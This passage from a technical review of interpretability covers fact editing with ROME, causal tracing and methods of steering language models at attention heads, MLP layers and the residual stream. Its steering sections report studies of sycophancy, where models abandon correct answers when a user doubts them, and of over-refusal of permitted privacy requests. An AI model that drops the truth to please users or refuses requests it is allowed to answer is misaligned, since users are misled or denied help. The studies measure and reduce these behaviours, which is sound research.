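| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME worked best at the last subject token, and its edits carried over best to paraphrases when made around layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing. Meng and colleagues take this as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts.

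When the model processes "The Space Needle", ROME's edit changes the MLP layer's output by $v_* - Wk_*$. Adding that vector directly to the residual stream at the same token would have the same effect, so the edit acts as a steering vector that applies to one subject. As with any steering vector, its success doesn't show that the edited matrix stored the original fact.

### Enrichment by MLP layers and extraction by heads

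The model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt, so information about the subject has to travel from the subject to that position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the whole route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

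They found that early MLP layers first add information about the subject to the residual stream at its last token. To measure this, they converted the residual stream at that token into scores for every word in the vocabulary, took the top 50, and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top 50 at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

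Next, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen words in nine neighbouring layers (five in GPT-J). Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

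Attention heads then extract the requested attribute. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the last token favoured the final answer over every other word for 68.2% of prompts, while an MLP layer's output did so for only 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's list, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent word. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights alone mapped part of the subject's name to the answer, like the relation heads that Elhelo and Geva later catalogued.

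Meng and colleagues hypothesize that MLP layers recall a fact and attention heads copy it. If Geva and colleagues are right, MLP layers instead supply many associations, attention heads choose among them, and part of the fact may be stored in the heads' weights.

The evidence for enrichment is less specific than the evidence for extraction. A word can appear near a subject in Wikipedia without being part of a fact about it, and a model's list may contain loose associations. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta". Zeroing ten layers at once may also cause damage unrelated to the subject.

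Researchers have since looked for the same arrangement in other models. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated causal tracing in a two-layer transformer trained on synthetic facts and again found that the earlier MLP layer had the larger effect. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model. Mamba has no attention heads, but ROME can be tried there because it needs only a matrix to treat as a memory.

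### Tracing strength and editing success

Meng and colleagues compared averages across facts and found that edits work best in the layers where tracing effects are strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the MLP layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit.

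For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and true answer $o$, they measured the tracing effect at layer $\ell$ as the share of the lost probability that restoring the layer recovers. They measured the success of an edit as the share of the possible increase in the new answer $o'$ that it achieves:

$$T_\ell = \frac{p(o \mid \tilde s, r, v_\ell) - p(o \mid \tilde s, r)}{p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid \tilde s, r)}, \qquad R_\ell = \frac{p_\ell(o' \mid s, r) - p(o' \mid s, r)}{1 - p(o' \mid s, r)}$$

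Here $\tilde s$ is the noisy subject, $v_\ell$ is the restored activation (in practice five neighbouring layers), and $p_\ell$ is the probability after an edit at layer $\ell$.

Facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was $-0.13$, so facts with stronger effects were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all the edited layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

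The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the variance is the difference between the last layer and the rest. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. ROME has almost no way to succeed there, because it changes the residual stream at the subject and no attention layer remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Success varied little at the other layers, which left little for tracing to predict.

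The conclusion still holds on measures with more room for variation. For success on paraphrases, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations. Even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added just 0.2 points.

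Replacing a fact might be too different from tracing one, so the study also tested four other editing problems. The table shows how much of the variance in editing success the layer explains, and how many percentage points the tracing effect adds. The fine-tuning method adjusts five neighbouring MLP layers and limits how much their weights can change.

| Problem | Aim of the edit | ROME: layer | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: added by tracing |
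|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a new, false answer | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave for the noisy subject | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Give the true answer despite a noisy subject | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

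Fact forcing is the closest to causal tracing because it uses the same noisy input and target. Even there, tracing added at most 3.2 points, and editing a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Why location and editing success come apart

Hase and colleagues offer the explanation that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where activations carry the fact during a run, while editing experiments show where changing the weights can best alter the answer. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit to another layer can override what those layers contribute.

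Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well, so a weak link between tracing and editing within those layers isn't a problem for their account. But Hase and colleagues point out that swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

ROME's second step largely removes this difficulty by computing a new $v_*$ for each layer, fitted to the layers that follow. The vector needn't resemble anything the model would have stored there. Gradient descent has a good chance of finding a vector that works as long as some later head can carry its effect to the last token.

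Causal tracing still has some use for editing, since it pointed to the last subject token, where ROME works best on average. The best layer also depends on what we want from an edit. When Hase and colleagues measured how well the edited model preserved its other knowledge of the subject, edits to later layers generally did better than edits to early ones, the opposite of the trend for their other measures.

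Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests methods for editing moral judgements, runs ROME at the default layer of an editing toolkit. The results above suggest that skipping the tracing does little harm when editing facts. The same may not hold for moral judgements, because the evidence for editing those layers comes from work on facts.

### Separating the source of a signal from its carriers

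A component can score highly under activation patching even when other weights produced the signal it carries. Sun and colleagues use Weight Patching to find the weights that produce the signal. This method copies one component's weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model.

They studied instructions such as writing in capital letters. For each kind of instruction, they averaged the difference in the fine-tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction, which gives a direction at one layer. Let $F(M, x)$ be the similarity between that direction and the stream of model $M$ on input $x$. The score of a component $c$ is the share of the gap between the models that its weights close:

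$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{c},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}\right]$$

$M_{\text{base}}^{c}$ is the base model with the fine-tuned weights for component $c$. For comparison, the activation of $c$ was also patched from the fine-tuned model into the base model on the same input.

Suppose the similarity is 0.20 in the base model and 0.70 in the fine-tuned one (invented numbers). If patching a head's activation raises it to 0.40, the patch closes 40% of the gap. If copying the head's weights raises it only to 0.22, the copy closes 4%. Most of the activation patch's effect then came from elsewhere in the model and passed through the head.

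Sun and colleagues tested three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on six kinds of instruction. Activation patching tended to rank heads and nearby neurons in the middle layers highest, while Weight Patching tended to rank MLP neurons in shallow layers highest. For the capital-letters instruction in the 3-billion-parameter model, ablating a few of activation patching's top-ranked heads sharply lowered performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Ablating the shallow neurons that Weight Patching ranked highest also damaged the behaviour, and restoring them brought much of it back.

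They also traced the 20 top-ranked heads back to the neurons that supply them. On average, Weight Patching had also found about 35% of these neurons directly. The heads attended more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model. Neurons in later layers seemed to turn the resulting signal into output.

The comparison probably understates the heads' contribution. Sun and colleagues copied only a head's query and output matrices, because heads in many models share their keys and values. They didn't copy the value matrix, which helps determine what information a head copies. A head may also have learned to use a signal that only the fine-tuned neurons produce, in which case copying the head alone does nothing. Copying heads and neurons in pairs would test this.

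Compute is another limit. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the smallest model, while estimating from gradients took six seconds. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model, but on only 49% in the largest. The experiments also concern instructions, so they don't show where a model stores facts.

### Editing a head instead of an MLP layer

Meng and colleagues also tried to change a fact through attention, by training the query, key and value matrices of all the heads in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This layer is near the one where attention had its largest effect in causal tracing. The edited model gave the new answer to the original prompt, but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it still described a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, the model described a symbol of Rome.

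This doesn't settle which site is better, because the methods differed as well. The attention edit used fine-tuning with a strict limit on weight changes. As the earlier table shows, that kind of fine-tuning also generalised poorly to paraphrases when applied to an MLP layer.

There is another reason to expect heads to be worse places to insert a single fact. Suppose we made a ROME edit to one head's output matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the key would have 64 entries, compared with 6,400 in an MLP layer. If the keys of unrelated subjects point in random directions, the typical size of the spillover factor $s$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for keys with $n$ entries:

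$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} = 0.125, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{6400}} = 0.0125$$

The head edit would then affect unrelated subjects about ten times as strongly. Real keys aren't random, so this is a rough estimate, but it favors MLP layers regardless of where the original fact was stored. Heads that extract answers also serve many subjects. Geva and colleagues found that the most frequently used ones encode hundreds of mappings in their weights.

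A large patching effect shows that a signal passes through a head, so the head is a sensible place to block that signal, but not necessarily the best place to edit. Changing weights further upstream may work better for replacing one fact or giving a model a behaviour it lacks. The only reliable way to find out is to edit both sites with the same method and a comparable number of trainable parameters, then test each edit on paraphrases and unrelated prompts.

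## Steering at heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

Steering makes sites easier to compare than editing does, because it leaves the weights unchanged. An experimenter can add a vector just as easily at a head, at an MLP layer's output or in the residual stream. When researchers have tried several of these sites, steering at heads has usually worked best. But the head interventions often also used more vectors, more layers or a more thorough search.

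### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), the best-known method for steering heads, goes as follows:

1. Collect two kinds of text, such as questions with true answers and questions with false ones. Run the model on each text and save every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart, and measure its accuracy on texts it hasn't seen.
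3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes.
4. During generation, add a vector to each of these heads that points from the average output on one kind of text to the average on the other.

To steer the residual stream, researchers usually pick one layer, average the difference between the stream on the two kinds of text, and add a multiple of that average to the stream. In most models, steering heads also amounts to adding constant vectors to the stream. In practice, the methods differ in which vectors they find and how many they add. If ITI picks 30 heads across ten layers, it adds a different vector at each of the ten layers, while the residual-stream method adds one vector at one layer.

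### Resisting a user's doubts

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared steering at all three sites on one form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In the form tested, the model answers a question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers this way, and Llama-3.2-3B 51.7%.

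They first trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy and the best on an MLP layer reached 97.3%. Probes on attention heads were accurate for only a few heads in the middle layers.

Near-perfect probe accuracy may mean little here. In the example dialogues, only the model that gives in opens its second answer with an apology, so a probe that reads the finished dialogue could do well just by recognising the apology.

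Each probe has a weight vector $w$, which points towards sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues used it to steer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\sigma$ sets the scale at that site, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from sycophancy. The table gives the model's accuracy after the user's challenge and the share of its correct first answers that it abandoned.

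| Intervention | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: abandoned | Llama: accuracy | Llama: abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 40.7% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| System prompt to stay truthful | 48.1% | 40.7% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, heads | 42.7% | 45.1% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, MLP | 45.1% | 42.6% | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction, heads | 53.6% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 39.6% | 43.9% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
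| Probe direction, residual stream | 46.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 44.2% |

Nearly all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 164, a fifth of TruthfulQA, so we can convert them to counts. On Llama, steering the heads raised the number of correct answers that the model kept when challenged from 41 to 63. The number of wrong answers that it corrected fell only from 20 to 18. The vector therefore worked as intended and didn't simply make the model keep its first answer, right or wrong.

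Gemma kept 59 correct answers instead of 51 and corrected 29 wrong answers instead of 19. More than half of the gain therefore came from questions it had first answered wrong, which is a useful improvement but not resistance to sycophancy.

Some of the differences between sites are small. On Gemma, steering the heads led to 88 correct second answers and steering the residual stream led to 77, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. The gap on Llama, 81 to 64, is more convincing.

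At the MLP layers, the probe's direction did worse than a random one in both models, so the probe didn't yield a useful direction there, though one may exist. In a separate test on Llama, steering one MLP layer with $\alpha = -10$ gave 41.5% accuracy, better than the 39.8% in the main comparison. Steering four MLP layers at that strength lowered accuracy to 36.0%, and even the first answers got worse. The published tables have no random control for the residual stream, so we can't tell whether its probe direction on Gemma did better than a random one.

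Genadi and colleagues also gave the heads an advantage by searching over both the number of heads and the strength, whereas they mostly steered the residual stream and the MLP layers one layer at a time. Because Llama normalises only the input of each layer, the head vectors that reached 49.3% would have had the same effect if added to the residual stream just after attention. So better vectors for the residual stream clearly exist, and the 39.0% is the result for one direction found by one probe.

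Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's reply to it, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole dialogue. The researchers suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the objection. But a head computes its attention weights before its output, so adding a vector to that output can't change where the head is attending. It could only change attention computed later.

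They compared the sycophancy directions with ITI-style directions for truthfulness and found an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across heads, which they read as a sign of opposing or independent mechanisms. The negative value means that steering away from sycophancy also moves the model slightly towards truth, which may be why Gemma corrected more of its wrong answers.

The gains varied in other tests. With a different split of TruthfulQA and a different judge, but the same steering settings, accuracy after the challenge rose from 36.0% to 45.7% on Gemma but only from 36.0% to 39.6% on Llama. On MMLU questions, steering the heads cut the share of abandoned answers from 52.0% to 44.4% on Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% on Llama, where the system prompt did just as well, at 58.3%. On ARC, a set of science questions, the share fell from 53.4% to 46.7% on Llama but hardly changed on Gemma.

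### Heads and layers with equal dimensions

Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, matched the intervention sites by size. They tested an assistant with a user profile of 26 fields, such as email address and allergies, and a policy listing the fields it may disclose. When asked for one field, it should output either the value or the sentence "I refuse to answer". Putting the policy in the prompt often isn't enough. Under the strictest policy, Privacy-Max, Qwen2.5-3B refused 67% of the requests it should have answered.

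The REPAIR method trains a probe on each attention head to predict whether the assistant should answer, refuse because of the user's policy, or refuse because the task doesn't require the field. It keeps the 10 to 50 heads with the best probes and takes a majority vote among them for each new request. If the vote is to refuse, REPAIR replaces each selected head's output with its average from examples of that kind of refusal. If the vote is to answer, it instead adds a vector that points from refusal to disclosure, because replacing the output could erase the value the assistant needs to report.

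Kim and colleagues measure errors with a single distance:

$$\mathrm{PED} = \sqrt{\mathrm{OR}^2 + \mathrm{OS}^2}$$

OR (over-refusal) is the percentage of answerable requests that the model fails to answer, and OS (over-sharing) is the percentage of forbidden requests that it answers. A model that gets everything right scores 0 on both.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the residual stream is 16 times as wide as a head's output, so Kim and colleagues compared steering 16 heads with steering one layer of the residual stream or one MLP layer. They used calibration data to pick the best target of each type. The table shows the error distance for each, with the prompt alone and the full version of REPAIR for reference.

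| Policy | Prompt only | Residual stream | MLP layer | 16 heads | Full REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-Max | 71.11 | 66.40 | 65.61 | 50.48 | 6.78 |
| Contact-Open | 77.74 | 75.63 | 71.83 | 55.48 | 34.68 |
| Health-Open | 58.79 | 55.15 | 53.47 | 47.48 | 32.51 |
| Preference-Open | 34.26 | 29.92 | 26.68 | 22.09 | 16.57 |

Steering at the heads did best under all four policies, beating the MLP layer by 5 to 16 points. This is the most direct support for steering at heads, because the number of dimensions can't explain the difference. But the Privacy-Max result is based on few cases. Its percentages are consistent with 85 answerable requests, of which the model failed on 41 when steered at the heads and 54 when steered at the MLP layer.

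Equal dimensions don't guarantee an equal push. REPAIR gives the disclosure vector at each head the same length, $\alpha$. Stacked together, 16 such vectors have length

$$\sqrt{16\,\alpha^2} = 4\alpha$$

If Kim and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ for a whole layer, the push there was a quarter as long as at the heads. Most of the errors in the comparison are failures to answer, as one would expect if the push towards disclosure was too weak. The heads may also have had a better predictor, since 16 probes can outvote one that is wrong, while a layer has only one probe.

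The choice of 16 heads also matters. Under Privacy-Max, full REPAIR used 20 heads and had an error distance of 6.78, compared with 50.48 for the 16 heads in the site comparison. Either the four extra heads make a very large difference or the two experiments differed in some other way. Repeating the comparison at larger sizes, starting with 32 heads against two layers, would help.

How REPAIR changes the heads' outputs can matter more than which site it uses. Under Contact-Open, replacing the outputs for both refusals and disclosures gave an error distance of 65.70, and adding a vector for both gave 72.52. Combining replacement for refusals with addition for disclosures gave 34.68. The largest difference between sites under that policy was 20 points. Under Health-Open, however, adding a vector for both did nearly as well as the combination.

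Kim and colleagues tested random heads only on the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

| Policy | Prompt only | Random heads | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-Max | 74.16 | 56.54 | 32.97 |
| Contact-Open | 75.69 | 54.36 | 18.99 |
| Health-Open | 42.06 | 31.74 | 27.67 |
| Preference-Open | 59.00 | 53.21 | 24.46 |

The paper calls the improvement from random heads marginal, but it is 72% of the improvement from selected heads under Health-Open and 43% under Privacy-Max. Random heads use the same procedure as selected ones, so they can do well if the signal is fairly widespread. Selection clearly helps under the other two policies. A random-head row in the 3-billion-parameter comparison would show whether even unselected heads beat a carefully chosen layer, in which case the advantage would come from spreading the intervention out.

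### How strong a push each site can take

One site may also look worse than another simply because the steering there was too strong. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It steers a model's parallel runs on the same prompt away from each other so that the answers vary.

Let the columns of $H$ be the activations of $N$ runs at one layer, and the columns of $V$ the vectors to add. At each token, the method looks for the $V$ that solves

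$$\min_{V^\top V = \alpha I}\; -\log\det\big[(H+V)^\top(H+V)\big]$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the steered activations span, so a larger determinant means the runs are further apart. The constraint makes the vectors perpendicular and gives each one length $\sqrt{\alpha}$. An exact search at every token would be too slow, so Zhu and colleagues take one large step from a good starting point. In their tests, this comes within about 2% of the slower method's result and takes about 3% as long.

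They compared two sites in Gemma-1.1-2B, which had to write 20 tests for each program in a set. One site was the output of all the heads in a layer, just before the output projection. They describe the other as the MLP output in the text but label it the residual stream in the results. The table gives the range over five sampling temperatures.

| Site | Strength $C$ | Program lines covered | Tests that run without errors | Tests with valid syntax |
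|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.1 | 7.3% to 12.1% | 1.4% to 1.7% | 86.5% to 91.5% |
| Heads | 0.5 | 33.0% to 40.0% | 3.8% to 4.4% | 78.9% to 80.3% |
| Other site | 0.1 | 31.1% to 33.5% | 6.0% to 6.6% | 87.7% to 90.8% |
| Other site | 0.5 | 0% to 0.05% | 0% to 0.02% | 24.8% to 28.8% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that heads tolerate stronger steering, and at $C = 0.5$ they do. At $C = 0.1$, however, the tests produced by steering the other site covered at least about three times as many lines, and more of them ran. With each site at its better strength, steering the heads gave slightly higher line coverage on average, while steering the other site produced more working tests.

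The strength $C$ isn't a common scale for the two sites. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha = C\,\|H\|_2^2$, where $\|H\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $H$. When the runs are still nearly identical, with activations close to some vector $h$, this value is about $\sqrt{N}\,\|h\|$. Each added vector then has length

$$\sqrt{\alpha} \approx \sqrt{CN}\;\|h\|$$

With 20 runs, the added vector is about 1.4 times as long as the activation at $C = 0.1$ and 3.2 times as long at $C = 0.5$. If the other site is the residual stream, a vector three times as long as the stream would drown out almost everything the model had computed. At the heads, it would drown out only one layer's attention output. The collapse may therefore show only that 0.5 was far too strong, and trying several strengths below 0.1 would be a better test of the other site.

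### Choosing heads by their causal effect

ITI and REPAIR both choose heads by probe accuracy, which doesn't measure a head's causal effect. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) choose heads by patching instead. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), extends patching to behaviours that show up over a whole response, such as writing in verse.

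Suppose prompt $p$ asks for an answer in prose and $p'$ asks for one in verse, and the model's responses are $r$ and $r'$. GCM runs the model on $p$, replaces the output of head $j$ with its output on $p'$, and measures how much more likely the verse response is than the prose one:

$$\mathrm{IE}(j) = \log \pi\big(r' \mid p,\; a_j := a_j(p')\big) - \log \pi\big(r \mid p,\; a_j := a_j(p')\big)$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so no one has to pick a telltale word or judge any text. The formula doesn't subtract the difference between the responses in the unpatched model, but that difference is the same for every head, so the ranking doesn't change.

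The sum may still depend mostly on the first few tokens, because the model predicts each token from the response so far as well as the prompt. Once a response has begun as a poem, another line of verse is likely regardless of the prompt.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three chat models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks: refusing harmless requests, criticising a haiku that the user loves, and answering in verse. They chose heads at random or by activation patching, attribution patching, zero ablation or ITI's probes. They then steered these heads by adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, replacing the head's output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts, or using a trained edit called ReFT. A response counted as a success only if another model gave it full marks for the intended change, relevance and fluency.

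Averaging their published success rates over the models and tasks gives the following.

| Steering method | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Zero ablation | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the average difference | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Replacing with a scaled average | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Trained edit (ReFT) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

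Each published rate is an average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, many of which work poorly. The rates therefore show how well a choice of heads works across many settings, rather than at its best setting.

Patching is the better way to choose heads if we then add the average difference, since activation patching beat probes in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The two perform almost equally well with replacement. Probes did better than every other selection method in five of the 27 combinations, and three of these used replacement. For example, when Qwen had to write in verse, probes had a success rate of 0.45 and activation patching 0.20. One possible reason is that the heads with the strongest effects also carry information about the question, and replacement destroys that information.

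Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report very small p-values for the overall advantage of patching over probes, but they treat 3,240 settings as independent observations. Neighbouring settings use mostly the same heads at similar strengths, so the p-values understate the uncertainty. The consistent results for adding the average difference are more persuasive.

They also steered all the heads at once, without scaling up the vector. This often worked about as well as steering a few selected heads with a scaled vector, depending on the model and task. Selecting heads may therefore be unnecessary for simple behaviours, though Li and colleagues got clearly better results on truthfulness by selecting them.

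Selecting heads didn't reliably reduce the side effects either. Steering all heads sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. But the methods that selected the fewest heads tended to lower MMLU scores the most, while steering all heads at the lowest strength did little harm to those scores. This may be because a few heads must be steered more strongly to produce the same change.

GCM was tried only on heads. It could rank MLP layers in the same way, and ranking both together would show whether the heads it selects are better places to intervene than the MLP layers.

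### What the steered behaviour means

A steering vector can produce the desired output without changing what we meant to change. In the haiku task, the prompts differ only in whether the user says "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku". A sycophantic model praises the haiku in the first case and criticises it in the second. Steering towards the second prompt makes the model more critical, but it may do so by making the model act as if the user hated the haiku, in which case the model would be just as sycophantic as before.

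Two other results fit this explanation. Steering a random 3% of heads achieved a 100% success rate on the haikus, so the signal seems easy to reach from almost anywhere. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied the best vectors to different prompts, in which experts state their opinions, the success rate was only 10% to 30%. Steering the model on haikus that the user already hates would help test the explanation. If steering reduces sycophancy, the model should become more willing to praise these haikus.

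REPAIR raises a similar question, because every refusal in its calibration data is the same sentence. The replacement activations come from the end of that sentence, so they may encode its wording rather than the decision to withhold information. One could test this by applying the same activations to a prompt that asks for a different refusal sentence, or for a code such as "0".

Function vectors come from the outputs of attention heads, and Shih and colleagues found that part of these vectors' effect was tied to particular labels. A vector taken from heads therefore does not necessarily carry the meaning of an answer, so tests of steering should routinely change the labels or wording.

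### What a fair comparison would hold equal

An experiment to find the best site should vary only the site. It would find the steering directions with the same method and add the vectors at the same layers and token positions. For each site, it would also try the same number of settings, choose among them on separate data, and use a random vector of the same length as a control.

Strength is harder to match, because steering vectors of equal length can have very different effects at different sites. It may be better to match the side effects, by increasing the strength at each site until the model's predictions on unrelated text have changed by a fixed amount, and then comparing the target behaviour. Genadi and colleagues measured how far steering the heads moved the model's output distribution, so taking the same measurement for the MLP layers and the residual stream would allow this comparison.

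In a pre-norm model, a further test could separate the effect of where vectors are added from the effect of how they are found. Researchers would first find the best vectors for a set of heads and calculate what they add to the residual stream in each layer. They would then use the same data and method to search directly in the stream at those layers for vectors of the same length as those additions. If the head vectors still work better, restricting the search to heads helps to find good directions.

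All the direct comparisons of sites described above used models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the results may differ in larger models. In Gemma 4 31B, a comparison with equal dimensions at each site would use 21 local heads instead of the 16 that Kim and colleagues used.

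## Subspaces of the residual stream

A variable that a model uses may not correspond exactly to a head or a layer. In the IOI circuit, four S-inhibition heads tell later heads which name to avoid. They send one signal for which name appears twice and another for whether that name came first or second. Mueller and colleagues swapped the outputs of different subsets of these heads between prompts and measured how far the result was from the result expected if only one signal had changed. For position, the best subset was heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, with a mean squared error of 2.45, while the best single head had an error of 5.81. For the name's identity, head 7.9 alone was best, with an error of 2.80.

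The position signal is spread over three heads, and one of them, head 7.9, also carries the name, so swapping that head changes both signals.

Intervening on directions in the residual stream can avoid both problems. The stream adds up the heads' outputs, so three heads can contribute to the same direction, and two signals from one head can lie along different directions. However, the right directions are difficult to find.

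### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions by gradient descent:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour, and choose one of its intermediate variables.
2. Collect pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair, work out what the algorithm would output on the base if the chosen variable had its value from the source.
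3. Choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream at one layer and token, and a number of directions $k$. Start with $k$ random perpendicular directions.
4. Run the model on both inputs. Replace the base activation's coordinates along the $k$ directions with those of the source, leave the rest alone, and let the model finish.
5. Adjust the directions to bring the model's output closer to the algorithm's, keeping the model's weights fixed. Repeat steps 4 and 5 over the training pairs.
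6. On new pairs, count how often the two outputs agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the rows of $V$ are the learned directions, each of length one, the swap in step 4 is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + V^{\top}V\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

People often describe the method as a rotation, because one can rotate the activation until the chosen directions line up with the first $k$ coordinates, swap those coordinates, and rotate back.

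Geiger and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. A small network takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and has to say whether both are true. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.940\,p - 0.342\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.342\,p + 0.940\,q, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The network answers "true" if $O$ is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

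The base input is $p=0, q=1$ and the source input is $p=1, q=1$. Changing only $p$ to its source value should change the answer from "false" to "true". The activations are $(-0.342, 0.940)$ for the base and $(0.598, 1.282)$ for the source. Swapping in the source's value for the first neuron gives $(0.598, 0.940)$, so $O = -0.26$ and the answer is still "false". Swapping the second neuron instead also fails, with $O = -0.86$. Along the direction $(0.940, 0.342)$, the base has coordinate 0 and the source has coordinate 1. Swapping that coordinate gives $(0.598, 1.282)$, so $O = 0.08$ and the answer is "true". The network therefore stores $p$ separately from $q$ along a direction that combines both neurons, rather than in either neuron alone.

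In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal), DAS found directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In that model, however, Geiger and colleagues could split the subspace into parts that represented the two words separately, so the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't show that a subspace holds the variable in the form we assumed.

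### How a patched direction can mislead

DAS selects directions for their effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can have the right effect even if the model doesn't normally use it.

Suppose an activation has two entries, and later layers read only the second. On prompt A the activation is $(1, 0)$ and on prompt B it is $(-1, 0)$. The first entry distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect, but it is dormant, because it is 0 on both prompts. Now patch from A into B along the direction halfway between the two entries, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The coordinates along $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ for A and $-1/\sqrt2$ for B, so the patched activation is

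$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1)$$

The second entry is now 1, a value it doesn't have on either prompt, and the output changes. Patching the whole activation would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the output unchanged.

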